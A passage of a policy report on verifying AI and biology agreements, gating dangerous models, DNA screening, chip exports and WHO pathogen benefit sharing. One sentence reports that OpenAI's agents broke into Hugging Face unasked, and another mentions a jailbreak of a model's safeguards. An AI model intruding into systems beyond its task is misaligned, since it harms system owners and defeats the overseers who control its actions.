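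### Responding to violations

A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council could then order extra monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the data centres involved. A country could leave with 12 months' notice but would have to hand over or disable its large clusters first.

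The UN imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons. China and the United States do, so a threat to bomb their data centres would be far less believable, and their compliance with an AI agreement matters most.

A government that detects a violation may also hold back from acting on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, says that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to keep the arms control process going. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles partly supports this. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking it, but did not leave until 2019. Its withdrawal freed both countries to build the missiles. An AI agreement would need a response within weeks, because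 a large cluster can finish a banned training run before diplomats have agreed on the facts.

### Efficient algorithms and hidden sites

Barnett lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls 3- to 60-fold each year. At the start of the agreement, an unregistered cluster of 16 chips would need two years to train a model at the 10^24 limit. After a year of such progress, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about eight months at the low estimate, or 12 days at the high one. As methods improved, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, and the search would become hopeless once a single home computer was enough.

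The range is too wide to tell how long a limit would last. The proposal would therefore stop the research, but Barnett warns that states may refuse to let outsiders into classified research programmes, and that rules aimed at people would not work on AI systems able to do research themselves.

Developers are also learning to train one model across many separate sites, so a government could keep every cluster below the registration limit and still carry out a banned training run. Inspectors could limit the memory of unregistered clusters, or ask internet providers to look for unusual traffic, but Barnett thinks a capable state might disguise the traffic.

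Hidden chips are a more immediate problem. Epoch AI's median estimate was that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025. If inspectors traced 99% of them, 6,600 would still be missing. Those chips, running in a single cluster, could pass the limit of 10^24 operations in less than two days, but would need about six months to reach 10^26. States may also refuse to open military data centres, and some could stockpile chips before an agreement began.

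A dangerous AI model would be hard to get rid of once trained. The files of a leading open-weight model take up about a terabyte, which fits on one portable drive, and developers save many copies during training. There is no way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Inspectors would also have to watch the thousands of small computers able to run the dangerous model. Barnett therefore wants governments to prepare before anyone trains such a model.

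### False alarms among 10,000 laboratories

In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring can miss a violation but never produces a false alarm. Real monitoring produces both errors. If violations are rare, most alarms can be false, as when AI is used to screen for secret weapons work.

Suppose five of the 10,000 biology laboratories under a treaty are breaking it, and a check catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The check would flag about 204 laboratories, of which only four or five are violators.

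Inspectors can improve on this by giving the 204 a second check that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently.

| | Violators still flagged | Innocent laboratories still flagged | Share of flagged laboratories that are violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one check | 4.5 | 200 | 2% |
| After two checks | 4.05 | 4 | 50% |
| After three checks | 3.6 | 0.08 | 98% |

A second check reduces the false accusations from 200 to four and requires only 204 visits. But each additional check lets more violators escape. On average, nearly one of the five escapes with two checks, and more than one with three.

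The improvement depends on the two checks making independent errors. If the first check flags laboratories that buy a lot of nutrient for growing bacteria, and the second flags those with large fermenters, both will flag the same vaccine makers. If half of the innocent laboratories that fail the first check also fail the second, about 100 of them will be accused along with the four violators, and 96% of the accusations will still be false. A better second check would use a different kind of evidence, such as samples from the site or interviews with staff.

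This is a good reason to follow an alarm with questions and a visit before any penalty. False alarms would be easier to handle in AI than in biology. Pilz and colleagues listed only about 500 large AI computing systems, so the same check would wrongly flag about ten, and inspectors could visit every one of those. In both fields, however, these calculations cover only the sites that inspectors know about, so the check would miss a secret laboratory that isn't on the list of 10,000.

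### What exists and what needs consent

For decades, governments have used satellites, seals, cameras, sales records and procedures for inspecting military sites. They could begin using these tools to check a register of the largest data centres fairly soon. Biology has well-tested tools too, including site visits and sampling, but these work best when inspectors already know where to look.

Tools that show what a chip is doing are at an earlier stage. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that could withstand a government's secret attempts to defeat them, and they knew of no significant progress as of late 2025. Barnett wrote in 2026 that such controls still had to move beyond prototypes and demonstrations. The same is true of methods for telling whether an owner who is trying to deceive inspectors is training a model or running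 a finished one.

Inspectors' access to foreign territory, limits on research and penalties for cheating all depend on political consent. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, puts the question of whether rivals will negotiate at all before the question of how to verify what they agree. Coe and Vaynman would reply that hawks in each country are less likely to block an agreement if the checks work well and reveal few secrets. Both can be right, since better verification technology makes consent easier to obtain but does not guarantee it.

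States can also withdraw their consent. New START, which replaced the 1991 treaty, was due to expire in February 2021. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, records that the United States and Russia extended it for five years. But inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty allowed no extension beyond February 2026.

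Scher and colleagues accept that there is no political will for their full treaty and sketch a gradual path towards it. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration and begin tracking chips. They would then open secure channels, report to each other each year on their most powerful systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs. Next they would test ways of checking how chips are used, before bringing a binding treaty into force. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 resembles an early part of this plan. Neither government has publicly offered the other a list of its data centres or a visit to one.

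Washington and Beijing may not always be reluctant to admit inspectors. The Soviet Union refused foreign inspectors for decades, then accepted them within a few years under Gorbachev, while it and the United States still distrusted each other. Barnett suggests that the two governments begin by sharing the locations of their major AI data centres. Each could check the other's list by satellite, without admitting inspectors.

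## Does restricting access to dangerous tools concentrate control?

Governments and companies can restrict a dangerous tool without a treaty or inspectors by controlling who gets it. Four such controls now matter most: AI developers release their strongest models in stages, holders of biological models and data choose who may use them, DNA suppliers screen their orders, and governments restrict exports of advanced chips. Each control gives whoever runs it some power. The amount depends largely on whether they also own the tool and whether a refused applicant can go elsewhere.

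### Staged release of AI models

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a draft announcement published by mistake, the company described it as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing to search their own software for weaknesses. A week later OpenAI opened GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of vetted defenders. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes the two approaches as a split between broad verified access and tightly gated release.

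Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Fable 5 was open to anyone and had safeguards against cyber misuse. Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to approved organisations. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic shut the models down for all customers to ensure compliance, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government's letter did not detail its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, and replied that the technique exposed only minor, known flaws that rival models could also find.

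Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's analysis, calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Two weeks later the government let more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June. The government gained a say over later releases without passing a law, because Anthropic agreed in return to work with it on the release of future models and to report malicious activity, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026).

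The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but said this process should not become "the long-term default", according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. In August OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra after tests found critical hacking abilities. It released the model in September, first to vetted participants in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, and some paying customers complained about the wait, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

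Anthropic's current rules, set out in its *Cyber Verification Program*, date from October 2026 and offer three levels of access. Defense Access covers defensive work and is open to individuals with a government identity document. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission, and allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access, for up to 25 users, covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days, but the rules offer no appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

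### Biological models and data

Developers of biological AI models, which predict or design proteins and DNA, mostly do not restrict access. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Assessors examined 57 of the most advanced and found that 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Of the tools they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open. The assessors found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to get, so developers do not seem to have been withholding the riskier ones.

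Some developers filter the training data and release the model openly. Evo 2's developers trained it on about nine trillion DNA letters but left out viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further. Filtering makes misuse harder, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot stop others from changing it.

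GISAID, a database of flu and coronavirus sequences, gives one organisation control over data that a whole field needs. Its users must identify themselves and accept its terms, which reassures countries that fear losing credit for their samples. In March 2023 it suspended several scientists' access after they analysed Chinese data from the Wuhan market linked to early COVID-19 cases, and accused them of breaking its terms. They denied it, but GISAID both set the terms and decided whether they had been broken.

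### DNA orders

DNA suppliers that screen orders compare each one with the sequences of dangerous microbes and toxins. If they find a match, they check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. Chan and colleagues regard this step as a critical control point, because a design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody turns it into a molecule.

Members of the industry consortium promise to screen, and they say they hold about 80% of commercial capacity. The proportion of all firms that screen is unknown because nobody keeps a public register of every supplier, and a promise to screen does not guarantee good screening. In a test conducted with the FBI's knowledge and reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped pieces of the 1918 flu virus to a biosecurity group that had no obvious use for them. The pieces were harmless by themselves, but the suppliers should have asked questions.

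AI also makes screening harder because much screening software looks for similarity to known threats, and AI can design proteins that function like those threats without resembling them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that suppliers' software missed many such designs. After an update, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

Screening is still largely voluntary. Groff-Vindman, Trump and colleagues called the guidelines "merely recommendations" in *The convergence of AI and synthetic biology* (2025). Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025. The American requirement for NIH grantees starts in July 2027, but it applies through grants, so it does not bind buyers using private money.

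Under voluntary screening, a customer refused by one supplier can order from another. This is the system's main weakness, but it also keeps any one supplier from having much power over science.

### Chips

The US Commerce Department requires a licence to export AI chips above set performance levels to China and some other countries. It introduced these controls in October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly. An exporter can appeal a refusal to a senior official in the same department, but the foreign buyer usually cannot. The 2018 export control law shields most licensing decisions from court review.

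This arrangement gives the president a lot of discretion. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the revenue. A government that can sell permission has a financial reason to keep the restriction even if it no longer makes anyone safer.

| What the gate restricts | Who decides | What a refused applicant can do |
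|---|---|---|
| Strongest AI models | The developer, sometimes with the US government | Reapply or try a rival developer |
| Biological models and data | The developer or database | Use one of many open models, but scarce data may have no substitute |
| DNA orders | Each supplier | Try another supplier |
| Advanced chips | US Commerce Department | The exporter can appeal within the department |

### The case for restriction

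A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, and users can then train the safeguards away. Since a developer that restricts a model by mistake can still release it later, some caution is justified even when the evidence of danger is incomplete.

Restriction also lets defenders search for flaws first. By June, Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, criminals could have used it to search the same software at the same time, and they need only one unfixed flaw to attack.

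The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a longer-term reason for limiting some kinds of openness in "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" (2017). He separates openness about code, science and data from openness about safety methods, capabilities and goals. A developer that is a year ahead of its rivals can spend some of that year on safety and still finish first. If it publishes its code and science, its rivals catch up, and it may lose the race if it takes any precaution that slows it down. Openness about safety methods and goals does not have this drawback, so Bostrom expects it to help.

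He assumes that the leader would spend its lead on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026, which suggests that leaders sometimes do, but a company can also be tempted to extend its lead.

### The case for open release

Bostrom's paper also contains the main argument on the other side. He expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, since people could use and build on new work cheaply. He also thought openness made it less likely that a small group would monopolise advanced AI and use it for its own ends. Whether a reader gives more weight to this argument or to his argument about racing will depend on whether they fear a monopoly or an accident more.

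Developers of open-weight models also argue that restricting access risks monopoly. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a 2024 essay that open models keep power out of the hands of a few companies and become safer because more people examine them. He also thought that closing American models would not keep them from China, because its spies could steal the weights. Meta had a commercial interest in this position because its business did not depend on selling access to models. The spying argument is also weaker than it looks, since theft by one government is less dangerous than release to everybody.

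Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and their colleagues argued in 2024 that critics should measure an open model's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what people could already do with search engines and closed models. Many open models add little risk by this measure. A model well ahead of everything else available is more likely to add substantial risk.

Academic biologists care most about checking and reusing one another's work. In May 2024 *Nature* published AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structure of biological molecules, without its code. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter objecting that they could not test the claims or build on them. DeepMind released the code that November and let academics apply for the weights. It had held back partly for commercial reasons, since a sister company was using the model to develop drugs, so the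 critics were right to be wary of restrictions justified by safety alone.

Biologists also point out that defenders need the same tools. During the pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict which coronavirus variants would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. A laboratory in a poor country may have access to such tools only through open models.

June's order is the best evidence that closed models create dependence. Customers worldwide lost access to Fable 5 in one evening because of a dispute they had no part in. No government could have done that to a model already running on the customers' own machines. But open weights transfer only some of the power to users, who still need chips to run a large model and far more to train its successor. The owners of computing capacity therefore keep much of their control.

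### How much do the tools help an attacker?

In biology, general-purpose AI has helped people much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. The best test is a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025 and reported in 2026. In the trial, 153 novices worked on laboratory tasks that simulated parts of building a virus. Some could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet.

Only 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) and 6.6% of the internet group (about five) completed the core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but their range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6. With so few successes, the trial could rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one. It also tested models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date.

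Other studies point to larger gains on computer-based tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity tasks. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the best model scored 43.8%, compared with 22.1% for virologists in their own specialities. According to a later analysis, the trial understates the danger because laboratory know-how is less of a barrier than people assume and newer models give much better guidance. No trial has yet tested that claim with novices in a real laboratory.

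The evidence supports restricting the strongest cyber models more firmly than it supports restricting general chatbots for biology. The Glasswing partners found thousands of real flaws, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Cyber attacks also don't require the hands-on laboratory skill that biological attacks do. The evidence on specialised biological models is thin. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish.

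### Who got in

Anthropic did not publish a list of the organisations it added to Glasswing in June, but Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* repeats a *Financial Times* list of 14 countries. Nine are in Western Europe or North America, and the others are Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. None is in Africa or Latin America. The organisations included Samsung, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

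Anthropic chose organisations whose failure would hurt the most people, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it favours large institutions in rich countries. The company thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need such tools. If the number is 200,000, the roughly 200 partners in June were one in a thousand of them.

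Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that people outside the programmes are often refused, even when their work is legitimate. In OpenAI's own test of advanced security requests, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests and the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. For Daybreak's lower tier, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders, the figure was only 2%. The low figure for the public is deliberate, because completing many of these requests would also help an attacker.

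### A four-month lead

Most estimates put open-weight models about three to eight months behind the best closed ones. If the lag is four months, a developer that restricts a new ability controls it for about 17 weeks before anyone can download something similar. Anthropic expected many rivals to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The table counts from 7 April 2026 and shows how long each group had before rivals were expected to catch up.

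| Who gained access to a Mythos model | Date | 4-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 first partners | 7 April | 17 weeks | 26 weeks | 52 weeks |
| About 150 more organisations | 2 June | 9 weeks | 18 weeks | 44 weeks |
| Customers of Claude Security | 21 August | None | 7 weeks | 33 weeks |
| Applicants under the three-tier rules | 6 October | None | 1 day | 26 weeks |

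The August date comes from Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, which announced that the company's code-scanning product would use Mythos 5. With a four-month lag, attackers could have had an equivalent before most defenders got the tool.

Defenders can do useful work in seventeen weeks. Customers of Claude Security, then running on a weaker model, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to CyberScoop. At that rate, fixing the 10,000 flaws that Glasswing's partners had found would take just over 14 weeks. It would actually take longer, because maintainers must check each report and users must install the updates. Anthropic says finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck, and three security organisations expect defenders to be overwhelmed in the near term, according to their joint report.

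The actual lag in cyber skills may be longer than four months, because Kimi K3 did poorly in the American and British cyber tests. Restricting access may lengthen the lag, since some trailing developers train on the leaders' outputs. Companies can also stop publishing weights. Alibaba, long a leading open-weight developer, kept Qwen4-Max closed in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

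Short restrictions can still add up to lasting control. If access to each new model is restricted until open models catch up four months later, each ability eventually becomes widely available, but those who control access always have a four-month lead.

Four months helps defenders much less in biology. The fastest vaccine so far took about 11 months from publication of the virus's sequence to first authorisation, and defenders would not know which pathogen to prepare for. DNA screening lasts longer as a safeguard because it doesn't depend on keeping a model secret, though it will weaken as laboratories buy machines that make DNA on site.

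### Limiting the gatekeepers

Published criteria let applicants see what they need and let outsiders notice unfair decisions. Anthropic's verification rules do this fairly well. They list the evidence accepted from each type of applicant, and a small testing firm without the usual accreditations can qualify with two certified testers, a recent report or client reference, and some public information about its services. But meeting the criteria does not guarantee admission, and Anthropic does not publish how many applicants it refuses.

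Anthropic also has a conflict of interest in setting these rules. It sells Claude Security, which uses Mythos, but does not yet let other companies use their special access to sell products in which customers can prompt the model themselves. This restriction has a safety reason, because Anthropic could not check those customers. But it also protects Anthropic from competitors, and Anthropic decides when the danger has passed.

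An independent body deciding who gets access would remove that conflict. The Microsoft-led team that studied DNA screening gave its sensitive data to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, where expert reviewers decide who may see them. The arrangement provides for a successor if the organisation closes, and for releasing material that is no longer sensitive. However, it covers one set of data and few applicants. A body handling thousands of applications a month for access to cyber tools would need money and staff, and developers would have to trust it with access to their most valuable product.

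Letting the government decide who gets access raises a different problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted extensive safety tests but objected to "the government picking the customers". Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process. The June order was neither transparent nor fair, because it gave no detailed reasons and applied to people by nationality, regardless of their conduct.

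Appeals are mainly available to companies with lawyers, and a researcher who is refused access to a tool has no comparable route. After Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, one court permanently blocked a government measure against the company and an appeals court upheld another, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. An appeal would also have to be quick, since anyone might be able to download the tool within four months. A fixed deadline of two or three weeks for a ruling with written reasons would be realistic in most cases.

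Researchers abroad could apply through their own country's AI safety institute, which can check local credentials better than a company in San Francisco. This would spread the power to admit people among several governments, but it would work only if Washington agreed not to exclude these researchers by nationality again.

An expiry date would force the gatekeeper to justify each restriction again. For a cyber model, the restriction could lapse when government testers find an open-weight model of similar ability, unless the developer shows that its own model is still more dangerous. Testers already compare such models, so this would need no new institution. The same rule would be unsafe for the most dangerous biological data, because a virus that could start a pandemic may stay dangerous for decades, whereas software makers can patch a flaw within weeks.

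## Can states that do not own the technology gain a share in it?

A government without its own frontier models or vaccine factories can ask the owners for access, or bargain for it if it controls something they need. Virus samples are the clearest example, because new strains often appear in countries that make few vaccines. Benefit sharing means giving part of the gains from shared materials, data or technology to those who supplied or lack them. Governments have argued over how to do this for viruses since 2006, but they have barely begun to discuss it for AI.

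### Indonesia withholds its viruses

For decades, countries sent influenza samples for free to a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories. WHO's experts used the samples to track the virus and choose strains for vaccines, and manufacturers used the strains without paying the countries that had supplied them. Late in 2006 Indonesia, where most human cases of H5N1 bird flu that year had occurred, stopped sending its samples of the virus.

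According to *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008), Indonesia was reacting to an Australian company that had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared samples without the supplying countries' consent. Indonesia complained that poor countries gave away viruses and then could not afford the resulting products. Production figures in *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (Garrett and Fidler, 2007) supported this complaint, since companies made only 250 to 300 million doses of flu vaccine a year, mostly for people in rich countries.

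Indonesia argued that it had legal sovereignty over viruses found on its territory. Fidler thought this plausible, since no treaty had created the network or obliged anyone to supply it. He was less persuaded by Indonesia's appeal to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which lets countries set terms for access to their genetic resources. That treaty protects plants and animals that countries look after, whereas Indonesia was trying to get rid of the virus.

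The United States replied that the revised International Health Regulations, WHO's rules on reporting outbreaks, required countries to share samples without conditions. But those rules took effect only in June 2007, and they mention "public health information", not samples.

In May 2007 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, asked the director-general to work out fairer terms. Indonesia resumed some sharing that September without any guarantee of vaccine. Its earlier refusal to share had put the issue on the agenda but also left scientists less able to spot dangerous mutations, including any that might have killed Indonesians first.

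### The influenza framework of 2011

The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework four years later. *Navigating the policy landscape*, a review of national laws on access to pathogens, explains that the framework's exchange works through two standard contracts. The first covers samples that move between laboratories inside WHO's network, and the second binds any outside company or institution that receives a sample.

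A vaccine maker that signs the second contract must choose at least two commitments from a list of six. For example, it can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as doses are produced, reserve 10% at affordable prices, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also pay a yearly Partnership Contribution. These contributions total $28 million a year, an amount originally set at about half the network's running costs. WHO's contracts cover roughly 400 million doses in a future flu pandemic.

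Signing before a pandemic matters because rich governments buy up the supply once one begins. But the world has had no flu pandemic since the framework started, so no company has had to hand over the doses. The framework also does not count genetic sequence data as biological material, so a company that works from a published sequence does not have to sign the second contract. mRNA technology has widened this gap. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's sequence in January 2020.

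The framework covers only influenza, so it did not apply to COVID-19. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but delivered fewer than one billion.

### Twenty per cent of production

In May 2025 the Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which extends the exchange to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. A committee had approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The United States, which was leaving WHO, took no part. Article 12 sets up the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system, under which countries are to share samples and sequence data quickly and, "on an equal footing", receive a share of what others make from them.

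Under the text in The World and Japan Database (2025), each participating manufacturer must give WHO rapid access "targeting" 20% of its production as it is made during a pandemic emergency. The manufacturer must donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at "affordable prices", with flexibility for its nature and capacity. The 20% is therefore a target with a firm minimum of 10% in donations, though most summaries give the figure without this qualification. WHO would distribute the doses according to risk and need.

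The treaty leaves the definition of "participating manufacturer" to an annex. The table shows why the definition matters when the world's factories make 100 million doses.

| Doses | Every manufacturer takes part | Makers of 60 million doses take part |
|---|---|---|
| WHO's target | 20 million | 12 million |
| Minimum donation | 10 million | 6 million |
| Reserved at affordable prices, if donations stay at the minimum | 10 million | 6 million |
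| Left for other buyers | 80 million | 88 million |

If people need two doses each, WHO's 20 million would protect 10 million people. But manufacturers made about 11 billion COVID-19 doses in 2021, and 20% of that would have been 2.2 billion, more than twice what COVAX delivered that year. WHO would also get its share while companies were still filling other orders.

Governments could still hold back doses made in their countries. The annex must make exports easier, but elsewhere the treaty only recognises that emergency trade restrictions should be targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary. The 20% applies only to a pandemic emergency. For a lesser international emergency, Article 12 requires only "options" for access.

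The agreement's terms on manufacturing are weaker still. It lists licences for producers in developing countries among the "options", and it requires any transfer of know-how to be "as mutually agreed", which it defines as willingly undertaken. A poor country can therefore expect to receive some vaccine under the agreement, but cannot expect to gain the ability to make vaccines itself.

### Why the annex is unfinished

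Negotiators began work on the annex in July 2025 and were supposed to finish by the Assembly of May 2026. They disagree mainly over whether a company must sign a contract before seeing a pathogen's data. In December 2025 more than 80 developing countries submitted draft contracts that would require this, according to *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'* (Sassmannshausen and Cullinan, 2026). These countries also want companies to pay a subscription and license their pandemic products to other manufacturers. Developed countries responded with a "hybrid" model just before the last round of talks ahead of the Assembly, according to *Developed Countries Propose 'Hybrid' Model Ahead of Pandemic Agreement Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). That round ended without a text, and countries agreed to ask the Assembly for up to another year, according to *WHO Member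 States agree to extend negotiations* (Africa Global Village, 2026).

The two sides set out their models in detail in July. *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the African countries' "federated" model, in which samples and data stay with the country or a regional body. A user registers once, sends a request through a central catalogue, and gets back only the results of an analysis that runs where the data is. A manufacturer must first accept the data holder's terms and sign a contract with WHO that sets aside 10% of its products as a donation and 10% at cost, which is stricter than the treaty's "affordable prices".

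The EU's hybrid model allows for the many platforms on which scientists already share sequences, some of them open to anyone without registration. Samples would go through a network of WHO-coordinated laboratories, and legal duties would vary with the type of user and the severity of the emergency. Critics of the federated model think it would slow research. Its African sponsors reply that a similar European system for human genomes answers queries in 5 to 30 minutes. But a vaccine designer may want the whole sequence rather than the answer to a query. Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, objects that the hybrid model would let companies use data anonymously and owe nothing for it.

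The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, called the demand for contracts "transactional" and said that an "ideologically driven" annex was holding the whole agreement hostage. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need for Binding Contracts with Pharma* that Indonesia, now speaking for an alliance of developing countries, answered that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had committed to. Article 12 calls for legally binding contracts between manufacturers and WHO, which supports the developing countries on that point, but it does not require a company to sign before it can see any data.

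Experience suggests that controlling access to virus samples gives a country less leverage than it hopes, because a virus that threatens the whole world will soon be available in many places. In 2016 Brazil's benefit-sharing laws held up foreign researchers who wanted Zika samples, according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*. The virus then reached Puerto Rico, an American territory, where American government scientists could easily collect it.

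Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, proposes that governments require any company that wants to register or sell a pandemic product to prove that it has a binding supply agreement with WHO. Companies would then owe doses wherever they got the virus. This gives more leverage than control over samples, because a company can do without a particular sample but not without permission to sell. But it depends on the rich countries with the largest markets, including the EU, agreeing to impose the condition on their own suppliers.

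Negotiators made slow progress over the autumn. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, a report for Third World Network, says many developed countries want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Other governments want to assess the risk first, because a microbe found in remote wildlife may not threaten anyone yet. Some developed countries also wanted access, without promising health products in return, to pathogens that might cause a smaller emergency. A delegate from a developing country said developing countries would not accept a duty to share samples on those terms.

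Heads of government at the United Nations have called for negotiators to conclude the talks on the WHO pandemic agreement's annex. At the November round, Algeria, speaking for the African countries, repeated its objection to "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The round ended on 13 November without an agreed text, though WHO announced significant progress (Boursorama, 2026, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*). Negotiators will meet again in January, February and March, and hope to finish before the World Health Assembly in May 2027.

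Until the Assembly adopts the annex, no state can sign the Pandemic Agreement, so none can ratify it. The agreement takes effect 30 days after the 60th ratification. Its other provisions must wait too, including its supply network and its duties to publish the terms of vaccine purchases. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) calls this an uncommon feature in international law. The rule protects poorer states, which would lose most of their leverage if rich ones could bring the rest of the treaty into force and leave benefit sharing for later. The drawback is that if a pandemic began in 2027, the world would face it with much the same arrangements it had in 2020.

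### Article X and the Australia Group

The Biological Weapons Convention contains an older promise of the same kind. Under Article X, members agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of biology. They must also apply the treaty without hampering one another's economic and technological development. But Article III limits this sharing by forbidding members to transfer biological weapons or help anyone acquire them.

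In practice, the Australia Group largely decides which biotechnology exports are restricted. Western governments founded this informal group in 1985, after Iraq attacked Iran with chemical weapons made from materials it had bought abroad. Its 42 member countries and the EU keep common lists of microbes, toxins and equipment, such as large fermenters, that need an export licence. The lists are not legally binding, but if one member refuses a sale, the others agree to consult it before selling the same item to the same buyer.

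Iran and other non-aligned states complain that these export refusals breach the spirit of Article X. They accepted a ban on biological weapons and expected open trade in return, yet a group they do not belong to treats them as suspects. They have asked for a procedure to settle disputes over refusals. A state that is refused a fermenter may need it to make vaccines.

The group's members reply that Article III obliges every state to prevent dangerous transfers, and that a state can't do so unless it can refuse exports. Their best evidence is from the 1980s, when an American collection of microbes lawfully sold anthrax to the University of Baghdad and Iraq used it in its weapons programme. Members also say that they refuse few requests, but this is hard to check because they publish little about their decisions.

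Both articles bind the same states, so neither side can settle the dispute by quoting the treaty. A sensible compromise would leave the final decision with the exporter but require it to give the buyer reasons and a chance to offer safeguards, such as a site visit. The August 2026 talks got no further than earlier ones. NTI reports that some states prioritized access for peaceful purposes, while others insisted on their sovereign authority to restrict transfers.

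### Sharing AI

Poorer states have less to bargain with in AI than in biotechnology. An AI developer can train on text from a country's websites without its government's consent, whereas a company that wants a virus may need the consent of the laboratory that holds it. Most proposals therefore ask the owners of AI to share it voluntarily, and these proposals differ in how much control the recipient would gain.

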